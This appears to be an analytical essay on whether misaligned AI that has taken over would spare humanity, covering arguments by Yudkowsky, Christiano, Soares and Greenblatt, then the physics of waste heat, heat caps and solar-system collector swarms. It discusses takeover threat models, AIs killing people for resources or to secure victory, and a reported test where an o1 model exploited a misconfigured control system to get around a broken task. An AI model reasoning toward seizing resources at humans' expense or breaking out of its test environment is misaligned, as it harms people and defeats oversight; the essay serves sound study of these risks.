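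Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for an AI with modest ambitions. If OpenAI's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on hard problems makes it more persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the program and had it print out the text. The test is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources for itself.

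The argument from many goals can also work in humans' favour. If an AI has so many preferences that at least one is probably insatiable, it may well also have one that concerns people. The insatiable preference gives it a reason to take the Earth, but perhaps only a very weak one.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replies in this way in the discussion below Soares's post. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh a gain that small.

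Christiano thinks an AI could plausibly care slightly about the civilization that created it, because people have so many weak preferences of this kind. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI could come to care in many different ways, and he knows of no believable account of AI psychology that rules them all out.

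He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. He thinks an AI that doesn't care about people at all could kill them for their resources, but that other causes are more likely. AI systems might fight each other and grab whatever helps them win. A weak AI might kill people because it has no safer way to take over. Or an AI might have a preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

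Soares answers that his post was only about what a completely indifferent AI would do. The two mainly disagree about how likely an AI is to care, and in what way. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but expects such an AI to replace real humans with an improved imitation.

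In an exchange under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he illustrates this by saying he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could also help them grow into beings that understood friendship. An AI with a similar attitude to people might care about them and still not leave them alone. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's online material, warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

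### How much time sparing people would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees with Christiano that the price is tiny. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He thinks the main cost to an expanding AI would be delay rather than lost matter or sunlight, and he ranks three ways of sparing people from the most to the least expensive:

1. Preserving the Earth would mean avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment. It would probably still cost less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.
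2. Keeping people alive in shelters would let industry ruin the rest of the planet. It would probably slow the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.
3. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer copies of their brains, might cost about a trillionth of its resources.

Only preserving the Earth would amount to a partition. The AI could still build much of its industry in space, but it would give up the head start from using the Earth without restraint. When a reader asked how long this would delay the AI, Greenblatt guessed less than three years and probably less than one.

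These figures are guesses, and the one for shelters assumes an enormous industry. Moving eight billion people in a month would require moving about 270 million a day, roughly twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. Greenblatt imagines that the AI would first expand at full speed, then pause once it could build shelters quickly. It would have to do this before environmental damage killed the people it meant to save.

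Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) gives figures for estimating the resources lost to such delays. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of even a light signal sent from here. The region a signal could still reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

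| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in 900 billion | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 9 |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 15 |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore corresponds to delays of about two days to five years. Greenblatt's claim that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the available resources holds even for a three-year delay.

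The sunlight that reaches the Earth would matter little to an AI that expands across the universe. The reachable galaxies contain at least 10²¹ stars, and by letting that sunlight through, the AI would lose less than a billionth of the light from one of them. If it needed the Sun's whole output for ten years to launch its probes, this would delay it by about a seventh of a second. Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the right fraction for an AI that stays in the solar system, but for one that expands across the universe, nearly all the loss comes from limiting the damage its early industry does to the Earth.

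Ord's rate assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. It applies to almost any speed of travel, since the proportion lost is nearly the same for spacecraft at 2% of the speed of light as for light itself. Ord points out that a year's delay would gain as much as it lost if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. If an AI still had years of work to do on its probes, sparing the Earth might not delay their launch.

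### A share of resources or a choice between galaxies

A billionth of everything is a small share, but it is about 20 galaxies. Whether an AI would give that up depends on how its concern for people works.

If each extra galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the last, accepting a year's delay to preserve the Earth makes sense only if the AI values the Earth more than three galaxies. The AI might instead care about proportional changes, so that losing 1% of its galaxies is equally bad however many it has. It will then accept the delay if it is willing to give up one part in 5 billion of its resources for the Earth. An AI of the first kind is less likely to spare humans in a larger universe, where the same delay loses it more galaxies, even though the universe's size was supposed to protect them.

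One reader of Greenblatt's notes objects that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that liked people slightly might never find them the best use of a galaxy, unless it valued variety or valued each extra galaxy less than the last.

Greenblatt replies that this describes a slight preference, whereas he uses "slight caring" to mean a willingness to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He thinks such caring is fairly natural. Even people who usually try to maximize total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to get one more galaxy, since they care about what they do to existing beings as well as how matter ends up. Critics doubt this would carry over to a superintelligence. One suggests that people ignore the size of a galaxy because they are bad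 at thinking about large numbers, a weakness a highly capable AI would be unlikely to share.

Greenblatt's distinction is clear, but it makes his claim harder to establish. An AI would have to do more than like having humans around. It would have to treat their survival as worth a fixed share of its wealth, or as a limit on what it may do to get more. Existing evidence about AI behaviour is of little help here, because no AI has ever had to choose between human survival and the resources of a galaxy.

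### Impatience and competition

Only a patient AI would lose very little by waiting. If an AI values things 1% less for every year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it gets by about one part in 1,200. That is some 50 million times the share of galaxies lost in a month. Such an AI would also care little about galaxies that take millions of years to reach. Most of what it wanted would be nearby, so the Earth would make up a much larger share of it.

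Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not spare people if a month's delay reduced the value it could get by much more than one part in a million. By that standard, even a discount rate of a few thousandths of a percent per year could be too high for an AI to spare them. But he notes that an impatient AI also has less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans now.

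Competition between AI systems could mean that an AI loses much more by pausing its growth to protect people. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that both double every month. If one pauses for a month, its rival's industry becomes twice as large as its own, and its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. If it pauses for a year, its rival's industry becomes about 4,000 times as large. The two together still lose almost nothing from the delay, but the AI that cares about people bears nearly all of the loss. Slower growth would reduce the disadvantage. If the industries doubled every year, a month's pause would leave the rival's only 6% larger.

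This is why Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect a long struggle over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner could spare people but might not want to. Greenblatt points out that rival AIs could also agree to slow down together. The agreement would then have to include humans, but another commenter notes that the AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humans out.

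### Other powers that might reward restraint

An indifferent AI might still spare people if someone else made it worthwhile. It might meet aliens who would trade for living humans or punish it for having killed them. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated weaker beings. Christiano suggests that humans who survived elsewhere could set up such tests and reward AI systems that behaved kindly.

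Acausal trade doesn't require the parties to meet. Each side predicts what the other would do and acts as if they had made a deal. An AI might spare its creators because it expected distant civilizations to do something it valued in return.

Greenblatt relies heavily on these possibilities. In the comments on his notes, he gives a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75% chance that some kind of trade would provide enough incentive, if the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states to sell to aliens, but says that one popular argument for acausal cooperation has always looked like "mumbojumbo" to him.

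Even if such buyers exist, they might not want the Earth left alone. Some could prefer stored copies of people to a living population, and a reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks copies would attract a wider range of buyers. An AI unsure what buyers would want could scan everyone, store the data and use the planet. By Greenblatt's ranking, this would keep its options open while giving up the fewest resources.

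### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate rough probabilities, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already taken effectively all power. He expects about 50% of living people to die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

He attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from trade, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. This gives about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from expansion. He adds about 5% for the takeover itself, since an AI might kill people to make its victory more certain, and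 about 4% for AIs that want people dead.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. In them, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at 25%, but in a later comment he raised the chance that it kills more than half of people to perhaps 35%.

At least some humans survive in most of his scenarios, but a partition may be less likely than survival. He also counts as survivors people in shelters on a ruined planet, and people who live on only as uploads if they would agree to this on reflection. He gives no separate probability that the survivors would still have the Earth.

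## Heat released on and under Earth's surface

An AI could leave humans all their land and still make it too hot to live on. Suppose it buys a desert, fills it with data centres and factories, and builds nothing outside it. Nearly all the energy it uses there turns into heat, which spreads beyond the desert.

Cooling doesn't solve this, because a cooling system only moves heat somewhere else. An advanced AI server rack is about the size of a large refrigerator and gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The cooling equipment also uses electricity, which becomes heat too. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of a data centre's electricity use at efficient sites and over 30% at inefficient ones. Fans and pumps pass all this heat to the air or a river, and winds and currents carry it across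 the boundary. The planet can lose the heat only by radiating it to space.

### How much added heat warms the planet

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives a first estimate of the warming. If the Earth radiates F = σT⁴ watts per square metre, a small rise in temperature ΔT increases this by 4σT³ΔT. To get rid of an extra ΔF of heat, the Earth therefore has to warm by

ΔT ≈ T·ΔF / (4F)

where F is 240 watts per square metre and T is 255 K, the Earth's temperature as seen from space.

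An industry whose heat equals 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would release 2.4 watts per square metre averaged over the whole planet, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts in total, about 60 times humanity's energy use. If all of it came from the Sahara, each square metre of the desert would give off about 130 watts, more than half as much as it gets from the Sun. The formula gives 0.6 °C of global warming.

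The real figure would be higher because warming leads to more warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has the same effect as adding about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If each watt of added heat causes about as much warming as a watt from carbon dioxide, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause 1.8 °C of warming, with a range of 1.5 to 2.4 °C.

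For comparison, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that human activity had added 3.10 watts per square metre by 2025, nearly all of it by changing the atmosphere, and that humans have caused 1.37 °C of warming so far. More warming will follow even if nothing else changes, because the oceans warm slowly and have absorbed about 90% of the excess heat since the 1970s. Warming from an AI's industrial heat would be delayed in the same way, so people would feel only part of it at first.

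Heat from human energy use is still a minor problem. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre. But at the average growth rate of the past 75 years, it would reach 2.4 watts per square metre in about 170 years, even if all the energy came from sources that emit no carbon dioxide.

Balbi and Lingam use a slightly fuller formula that starts from the surface temperature of 288 K and keeps the greenhouse effect fixed. It gives a warming of 0.7 °C for 2.4 watts per square metre. They compare it with Mark Flanner's 2009 climate simulation of the heat released in the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. At 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula predicts a warming of 0.36 °C, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C in those regions. The results are close enough to show that the formula is about right, though a little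 low, as expected for one that leaves out most feedbacks.

### Which power sources add heat

A fission reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the uranium, so all its heat, including the heat lost at the power station, is new to the surface. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so a data centre drawing one watt from it adds about three watts of heat to the planet. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would do much the same. Even if fusion fuel were nearly limitless, its use would still be limited by how much heat the planet can lose.

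Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat to the Earth if the satellites collect sunlight that would have missed it. Each watt delivered adds a little over one watt of heat, because the receiver on the ground turns some of the incoming beam into heat.

Solar panels on the ground are different. Most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, and they only add heat by reflecting less light than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam express the added heat as a fraction of the power that the panels capture:

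added heat / captured power = (A − Aₚ) / (1 − Aₚ)

where A is the share of sunlight reflected before the panels went up and Aₚ is the share the panels reflect. If A is 0.3, the Earth's average, and the panels are perfectly black, each captured watt adds 0.3 watts of heat.

They call this a lower bound because real panels turn only part of the captured light into electricity, and the difference can be large. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight, and the panels that cover it reflect 10% and turn 20% into electricity, the desert absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight. Each watt of electricity then adds about 1.25 watts of heat, or somewhat less after allowing for the air above. On dark ground that reflects about 10%, the same panels would add almost nothing. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect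 energy that is already flowing. For solar this is roughly true over dark ground, but not in the bright deserts where an AI would find the most sunlight.

### The Kelvin limit

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how soon heat from growing energy use could bring the Earth's surface to 373 K, or 100 °C. They call this the Kelvin limit. Smith works at Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, and the paper presents solar collectors in space as the obvious next step.

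Their formula for the time until the limit is

t = k / r

where r is the growth rate and

k = ln[(P / D₀)·((T₂ / T₀)⁴ − 1)]

P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, D₀ is energy demand today, T₀ is the starting temperature and T₂ is 373 K. The expression in square brackets is the factor by which demand must grow for its heat to bring the Earth to T₂. It comes to about 22,000, so k is about 10. At 1% annual growth, demand reaches this limit in 1,000 years. At 15%, the paper's figure for the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, it takes 67 years.

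That last figure depends on a mismatch, because their calculation starts with all the energy the world uses, 633 exajoules a year, and applies the 15% growth rate of data centres. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the IEA, an average of 47 gigawatts, or about 1/420 of the world's energy use. The world's total energy supply grew by only 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Nachtrieb and Smith don't expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else until around 2050, and a simulation later in their paper uses separate growth rates for AI and the rest of the economy.

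Starting from 47 gigawatts instead gives a k of about 16 and a time of 107 years. The rest of the world's energy use hardly affects this time, because at 2% growth it would release about 0.3 watts per square metre by then, compared with the roughly 860 needed to reach the limit.

A smaller problem is that k = 10 also requires T₀ to be 255 K, the temperature of the Earth as seen from space, whereas the 373 K is meant to be a surface temperature. Starting from the surface temperature of 288 K brings the two dates forward to 62 and 102 years. The growth rate has a larger effect. The IEA says data centres' electricity use grew by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, and projects growth of 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. At 12% a year, the 107 years would become about 134.

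Nobody knows whether any such rate could last a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow growth, including the price of electricity, a shortage of training data and more efficient hardware. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025 because people used AI more and for harder tasks. But an AI that built its own power plants and factories might grow much faster than 15% a year. If its industry started at 47 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would reach the Kelvin limit in 23 years.

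### Dangerous warming long before boiling

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, points out that people would be in serious trouble well before the surface reached 100 °C, and calls 67 years an upper bound. But the post takes the starting demand to be that of data centres alone, and on that reading the paper's figure should have been about 107 years.

Balbi and Lingam cite several lower thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, because species that could survive the heat itself would lose others they depend on. At about 12 °C, heat stress would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its water to space.

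Their formula becomes too optimistic at such high temperatures because it assumes that a hotter planet can always radiate more, which isn't true of a planet with oceans. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains that in a hot, steamy atmosphere, the radiation that escapes to space comes from a high layer, and the way water vapour condenses fixes that layer's temperature. Warming the surface adds vapour beneath the layer without making it hotter. The planet therefore can't radiate much more than about 300 watts per square metre (the calculations the paper cites give 290 and 310). If it takes in more than that, the surface keeps heating until it reaches about 1,400 K, by which time the oceans have evaporated.

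The Earth absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. In *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, Kane and Miles (2026) study planets that are also heated from inside, as their stars' gravity bends and squeezes them. They add this heat to the starlight and use 295 watts per square metre as the threshold for a runaway greenhouse. Heat from machines should have the same effect as heat from tides, so an AI's industry would need to add about 55 watts per square metre, or 1,400 times humanity's energy use, to reach the threshold. This figure is rough, since the estimates Kane and Miles cite for the sunlight needed range from 6% more than the Earth receives to about 40% more for a slowly rotating planet. Goldblatt and Watson also warn that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

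Waste heat could be worse than carbon dioxide in one way, because it adds to the heat the planet has to shed, and enough of it would exceed what a steamy atmosphere can radiate. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for the planet to shed the 240 watts per square metre it absorbs, but a steamy atmosphere can still radiate that much. Goldblatt and Watson therefore think carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause a full runaway, though they don't rule it out completely.

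They also explain that some liquid ocean would remain above 100 °C, up to 647 K (374 °C), because water that evaporates adds to the air pressure and so raises the boiling point.

The table gives the time from 2024 to each threshold at Nachtrieb and Smith's 15% growth. The rows for 6 °C and 12 °C use Balbi and Lingam's formula, which leaves out feedbacks that would make those temperatures come sooner.

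| Heat added (W/m²) | Result | If all energy use grows at 15% | If only data centres' use does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | About 2 °C of warming, with feedbacks | 27 years | 68 years |
| 21 | 6 °C without feedbacks | 42 years | 82 years |
| 43 | 12 °C without feedbacks | 47 years | 87 years |
| 55 | Possible runaway greenhouse | 48 years | 89 years |
| 860 | Nachtrieb and Smith's Kelvin limit | 67 years | 107 years |

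Sixty-seven years happens to be roughly how long data centres growing at 15% a year would take to warm the planet by 2 °C with their heat alone, a much milder outcome. At that point the industry would be only 21 years from a possible runaway greenhouse. The oceans warm slowly, which would delay the temperature rise but wouldn't make it any easier to stop an industry still growing at that rate.

None of this is specific to AI. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s that the heat people produce could rival the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years. Balbi and Lingam conclude that any civilisation on an Earth-like planet would lose its habitable climate within about 1,000 years if its energy use kept growing by 1% a year. They say it could avoid this by ending that growth or by moving the energy use off the planet, perhaps to lifeless worlds.

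### Heat in deep rock

Putting the machines underground, as Reser proposes, would separate them from people, and rock is a good insulator. The time heat takes to spread through a distance L of rock is roughly

t ≈ L² / κ

where κ is the thermal diffusivity, about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for most rocks. Heat from a machine 100 metres down takes about 300 years to reach the surface. From one kilometre it takes about 32,000 years, and from ten kilometres about three million. People living above a deep machine would therefore not feel its heat for a very long time (the same delay could make it hard to detect).

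Unfortunately for the machine, the heat has to go somewhere in the meantime. The steady flow through a layer of rock is

q = λ·ΔT / L

where λ is the rock's conductivity, about 3 watts per metre per kelvin, and ΔT is the temperature difference across the layer. Even if the bottom of a ten-kilometre layer were 1,000 K hotter than the top, only 0.3 watts would get through each square metre. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about 330 square kilometres of rock above it to lose its heat this way. In space, it would need 0.22 square kilometres of radiator at room temperature.

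A difference of 1,000 K isn't realistic either, since wet granite starts to melt at around 700 °C and ordinary silicon chips fail far below that. If the hardware instead ran at 100 °C, one kilometre down, each square metre of rock could carry away about 0.17 watts on top of the heat that already flows up from below, so the same data centre would need about 600 square kilometres. Cooling gets harder with depth. Ten kilometres down, the rock is already at 250 to 300 °C, so an AI would have to refrigerate conventional chips, which takes more power and produces more heat.

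An AI could also store heat in the rock. Warming a cubic kilometre of rock by 100 °C takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, the heat a 100-megawatt data centre releases in 80 years. Heat spreads only about 30 metres through rock in 30 years, so the AI would have to run pipes through the whole cubic kilometre, spaced a few tens of metres apart. That seems feasible for one data centre, and perhaps for thousands.

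Storing heat in underground rock works less well for a large industry. An industry that released 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would have to heat about 150,000 cubic kilometres of fresh rock every year, a block ten kilometres deep and over 120 kilometres on each side. Rock expands as it warms, so the ground above would rise by roughly ten metres, probably with earthquakes. The heat would also start to leak upward, faster than the formula predicts wherever groundwater could carry it.

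The remaining source of power is the Earth's heat flow of 47 terawatts, or 0.09 watts per square metre. Most of it may come from radioactive elements, for which Balbi and Lingam use a figure of 0.074 watts per square metre. This heat will reach the surface anyway, so an AI that used it on the way up wouldn't warm the planet. But about two-thirds of it comes out through the ocean floor, and geothermal plants convert only about an eighth of the heat they take in to electricity. Even if an AI could tap the flow under all the Earth's land, it would get less than 2 terawatts. That is about 40 times what data centres used in 2024, and less than a tenth of what humanity uses in total.

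Deep rock therefore has room for an AI that needs a few terawatts and doesn't keep growing. A larger AI would have to pipe its heat to the surface, where it would warm people as much as if the machines were there.

### A cap on heat

Heat spreads across borders, so a partition on Earth would also need to limit how much heat each side releases. Regulators already limit the heat that power stations discharge into rivers, but those limits protect individual rivers, and this one would have to cover the whole planet.

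Zhu and Zhu's "capacity margin" is close to this idea. It is the gap between the heat a civilisation releases and the most the Earth can take without ecological collapse. They give no value for that maximum, and they treat it as a single threshold, though much of the damage would occur before heat reached it. A cap would have to be well below any runaway threshold, low enough that people could accept the warming.

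For example, the cap could be 0.1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That is 0.24 watts per square metre, or about 120 terawatts, six times the power humanity uses now. Releasing that much heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.2 °C, including feedbacks, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

Humans and the AI would then have to divide the total of about 120 terawatts. Humans might want enough for everyone to live as Americans do now, using about 9 kilowatts each. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about 75 terawatts. The AI could have the other 45, nearly 1,000 times what data centres used in 2024, but at 15% annual growth it would reach that limit in about 46 years. Each region would also need its own limit, because a global one wouldn't stop the AI from releasing all its heat next to one city.

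The rule would have to count heat rather than electricity, or it would include only about a third of the heat a nuclear plant releases. It would also have to convert changes in reflectivity into watts, so that solar panels on bright sand counted for more than panels on dark soil. Heat brought up from underground would count, except for the part that would have reached the surface anyway. Rocket launches should count too. Zhu and Zhu point out that a data centre in orbit has to run long enough to make up for the heat of launching it.

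Credits are harder to handle. Zhu and Zhu suggest an exchange rate that would offset the heat from computing with the heat it saves elsewhere, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. By that measure, an AI that saved ten joules for each one it used would be cooling the planet. But someone would have to estimate how much fuel the ships would have burned without it, and the AI would gain from a high estimate. Zhu and Zhu also expect that an AI left to expand freely would eventually release more heat than it saved.

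An AI might also ask to release more heat in return for reflecting sunlight away, which could work for as long as the reflectors did. Goldblatt and Watson doubt that reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would last long enough to protect the Earth from a runaway greenhouse effect, and think that even sunshades in space might need too much maintenance. If the reflectors failed, the planet would be exposed to the full heat of an industry that should not have been allowed to grow so large.

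The last thing to settle is what sets off the brakes. Temperature would be a poor trigger because the oceans delay the warming and because other changes would hide it. The sunlight that the Earth absorbs has been rising by 0.83 watts per square metre each decade, more than three times the whole cap in this example. It would be better to meter the power plants and start slowing down at a set number of watts. How far below the cap that number should be depends on how fast the industry grows and how long it takes to stop:

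trigger = cap × 2^(−s/d)

where s is the time needed to stop growth and d is the doubling time. At 15% growth, with d at 4.6 years, an industry that needs three years to stop should start at 64% of its cap. If it doubles every year, it should start at 12.5%. If it doubles every month, it would have to start at less than a billionth of its cap, which for a cap of 45 terawatts is about 650 watts, so a rule for an industry like that would have to limit its growth from the beginning.

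## Sunlight and heat from an industry around the Sun

An AI that built only in space wouldn't heat the ground, and it could use far more energy than any cap on the Earth's surface would allow. But its machines could block sunlight that the Earth depends on. In *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a LessWrong user asked how badly off people would be, and how soon, if an AI left the Earth alone but turned the rest of the solar system into solar collectors. The answer depends mainly on how large the swarm of collectors is and whether it is inside or outside the Earth's orbit.

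### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that a civilisation might capture all the energy its star gives off. He at first described a "spherical shell", but according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), he knew a solid shell would be very unstable and had in mind a swarm of separate collectors.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how to build such a swarm from Mercury. In their plan, machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They dig up rock and metal and launch it into space, where factories turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the machines use it to launch more material.

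The plan assumes that the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch, and that a tenth of this is used to lift material, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. It also assumes that launched material takes five years to become working collectors, and that only half of the planet's material is suitable for building them. With these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can power the lifting of enough material in five years to make nearly 700 square kilometres more.

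Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The usable half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, would form a layer of 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron.

To grow from one square kilometre to the whole sphere in 31 years, the swarm has to double in area about every seven months. The table shows what this would do to sunlight on the Earth, assuming steady doubling and collectors on random orbits. Such collectors often shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the share of light they block as

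1 − e^(−τ)

where τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere.

| Time before completion | Collector area as a share of the sphere | Sunlight blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3.8 years | 1% | 1% |
| 1.9 years | 10% | 10% |
| 7 months | 50% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 63% |

People on Earth would therefore notice almost nothing for about 27 years and then lose most of their daylight in the last four. At the end, 37% of the light would still get through, unless the AI arranged the collectors so they didn't overlap.

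Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* calls Armstrong and Sandberg's work a striking example of exploratory engineering, the practice of working out a detailed and plausible route to a future technology. Their work is good evidence that physics allows a swarm, but weaker evidence for when one would be built. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, objects that the launch machinery would melt. If the AI sent the Sun's whole output to Mercury and all of that energy became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K.

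The delay could be about 850 years if the AI took all of Mercury apart at 2,000 K, roughly the temperature at which the planet's rock and iron melt. Mercury would radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts at that temperature, and the post assumes that lifting material produces as much waste heat as useful work. But the post also suggests making the collectors lighter. If they weighed a hundredth as much, the AI would need only a hundredth of Mercury, and lifting that would take about 14 years. The objection is therefore much stronger against a heavy swarm than against a light one.

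### The gap that the Earth needs

A swarm of collectors inside the Earth's orbit must leave a region empty, called a keep-out zone, to keep the Earth fully lit. The two common figures for the zone's size differ by a factor of nearly 100,000.

The smaller is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, which is the share of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts. It describes a hole that follows the Earth around its orbit. The larger describes a band that stays empty all the way round, so that the Earth has a clear view of the Sun wherever it is. Seen from the Sun, the Earth has an angular radius of

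α = R / d = 6,371 km / 149,600,000 km = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ radians

or about 0.0024 degrees. The band has to extend this far above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit. A band between latitudes −α and +α covers a fraction sin α of any sphere, and for such a small angle sin α is almost equal to α. The band therefore takes up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point. In fact it is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light from its edges reaches the Earth along slanting paths. At a distance r from the Sun, a hole that leaves the whole solar disc visible needs a radius of

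ρ = R☉(1 − r/d) + R(r/d)

where R☉ is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres. At Mercury's distance, ρ is about 430,000 kilometres. The moving hole then covers 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and the fixed band about 0.7%. Most of the light that goes through would miss the Earth, so collectors farther out could still catch it. Without them, the hole costs the AI about 30,000 times as much light as the usual figure suggests. That is still only one part in 70,000, and whether an AI would give it up depends on its goals.

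Another problem with the band is that a collector orbiting freely can't stay out of it. The plane of every orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun's centre. A collector on a tilted orbit therefore crosses the central plane twice per orbit, as Lacki (2025) explains in *Ground to Dust*, and one on an untilted orbit never leaves it.

A very light collector could avoid the band by hovering. If it weighs less than about 0.8 grams per square metre, the pressure of sunlight can hold it up against the Sun's gravity without orbital motion. This limit is about 1/5,000 of the weight per square metre in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. Lacki warns that such collectors would be unsteady, because a collector that tilts loses some of its support.

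Heavier collectors would have to leave a hole that moves with the Earth. At Mercury's distance they orbit the Sun in 88 days, so one in the Earth's orbital plane would pass between the Earth and the Sun every 116 days and take about six and a half hours to cross the hole. It could turn edge-on during the crossing. Collectors on tilted orbits could instead cross the Earth's orbital plane when they are not between the Earth and the Sun. An orbit slightly larger than Mercury's takes exactly a quarter of a year, so a collector there would cross the plane on the same dates every year, and the AI could choose suitable dates.

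Either method needs constant upkeep. The planets' gravity and uneven pressure from sunlight would slowly upset the timing, and a collector with a broken steering system would no longer turn aside. Armstrong and Sandberg think course corrections would be easy for machines with so much energy. That seems right while someone is running the swarm, but the gap would gradually fill if the AI broke down or humans managed to switch it off.

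### Whether the Earth would freeze

The Earth would freeze behind a complete swarm only if the AI's waste heat went somewhere else. Yudkowsky accounts for this heat in his essay for MIRI, where he asks for a gap to let through sunlight "not transformed to infrared".

A swarm must radiate away nearly all the energy it absorbs, as infrared light. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) explains that even light a collector reflects back onto the Sun must eventually come out again. So if a swarm inside the Earth's orbit radiates evenly in all directions, the Earth still receives about 1,361 watts per square metre.

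If a complete sphere surrounded the Sun at Mercury's distance, the Sun's energy would reach Earth in a form that plants can't use. The outside of the sphere would be at about 630 K, and most of its radiation would have wavelengths several times longer than those of visible light. Photosynthesis and human solar power would stop, and the sky would be dark all day even if the air were warm.

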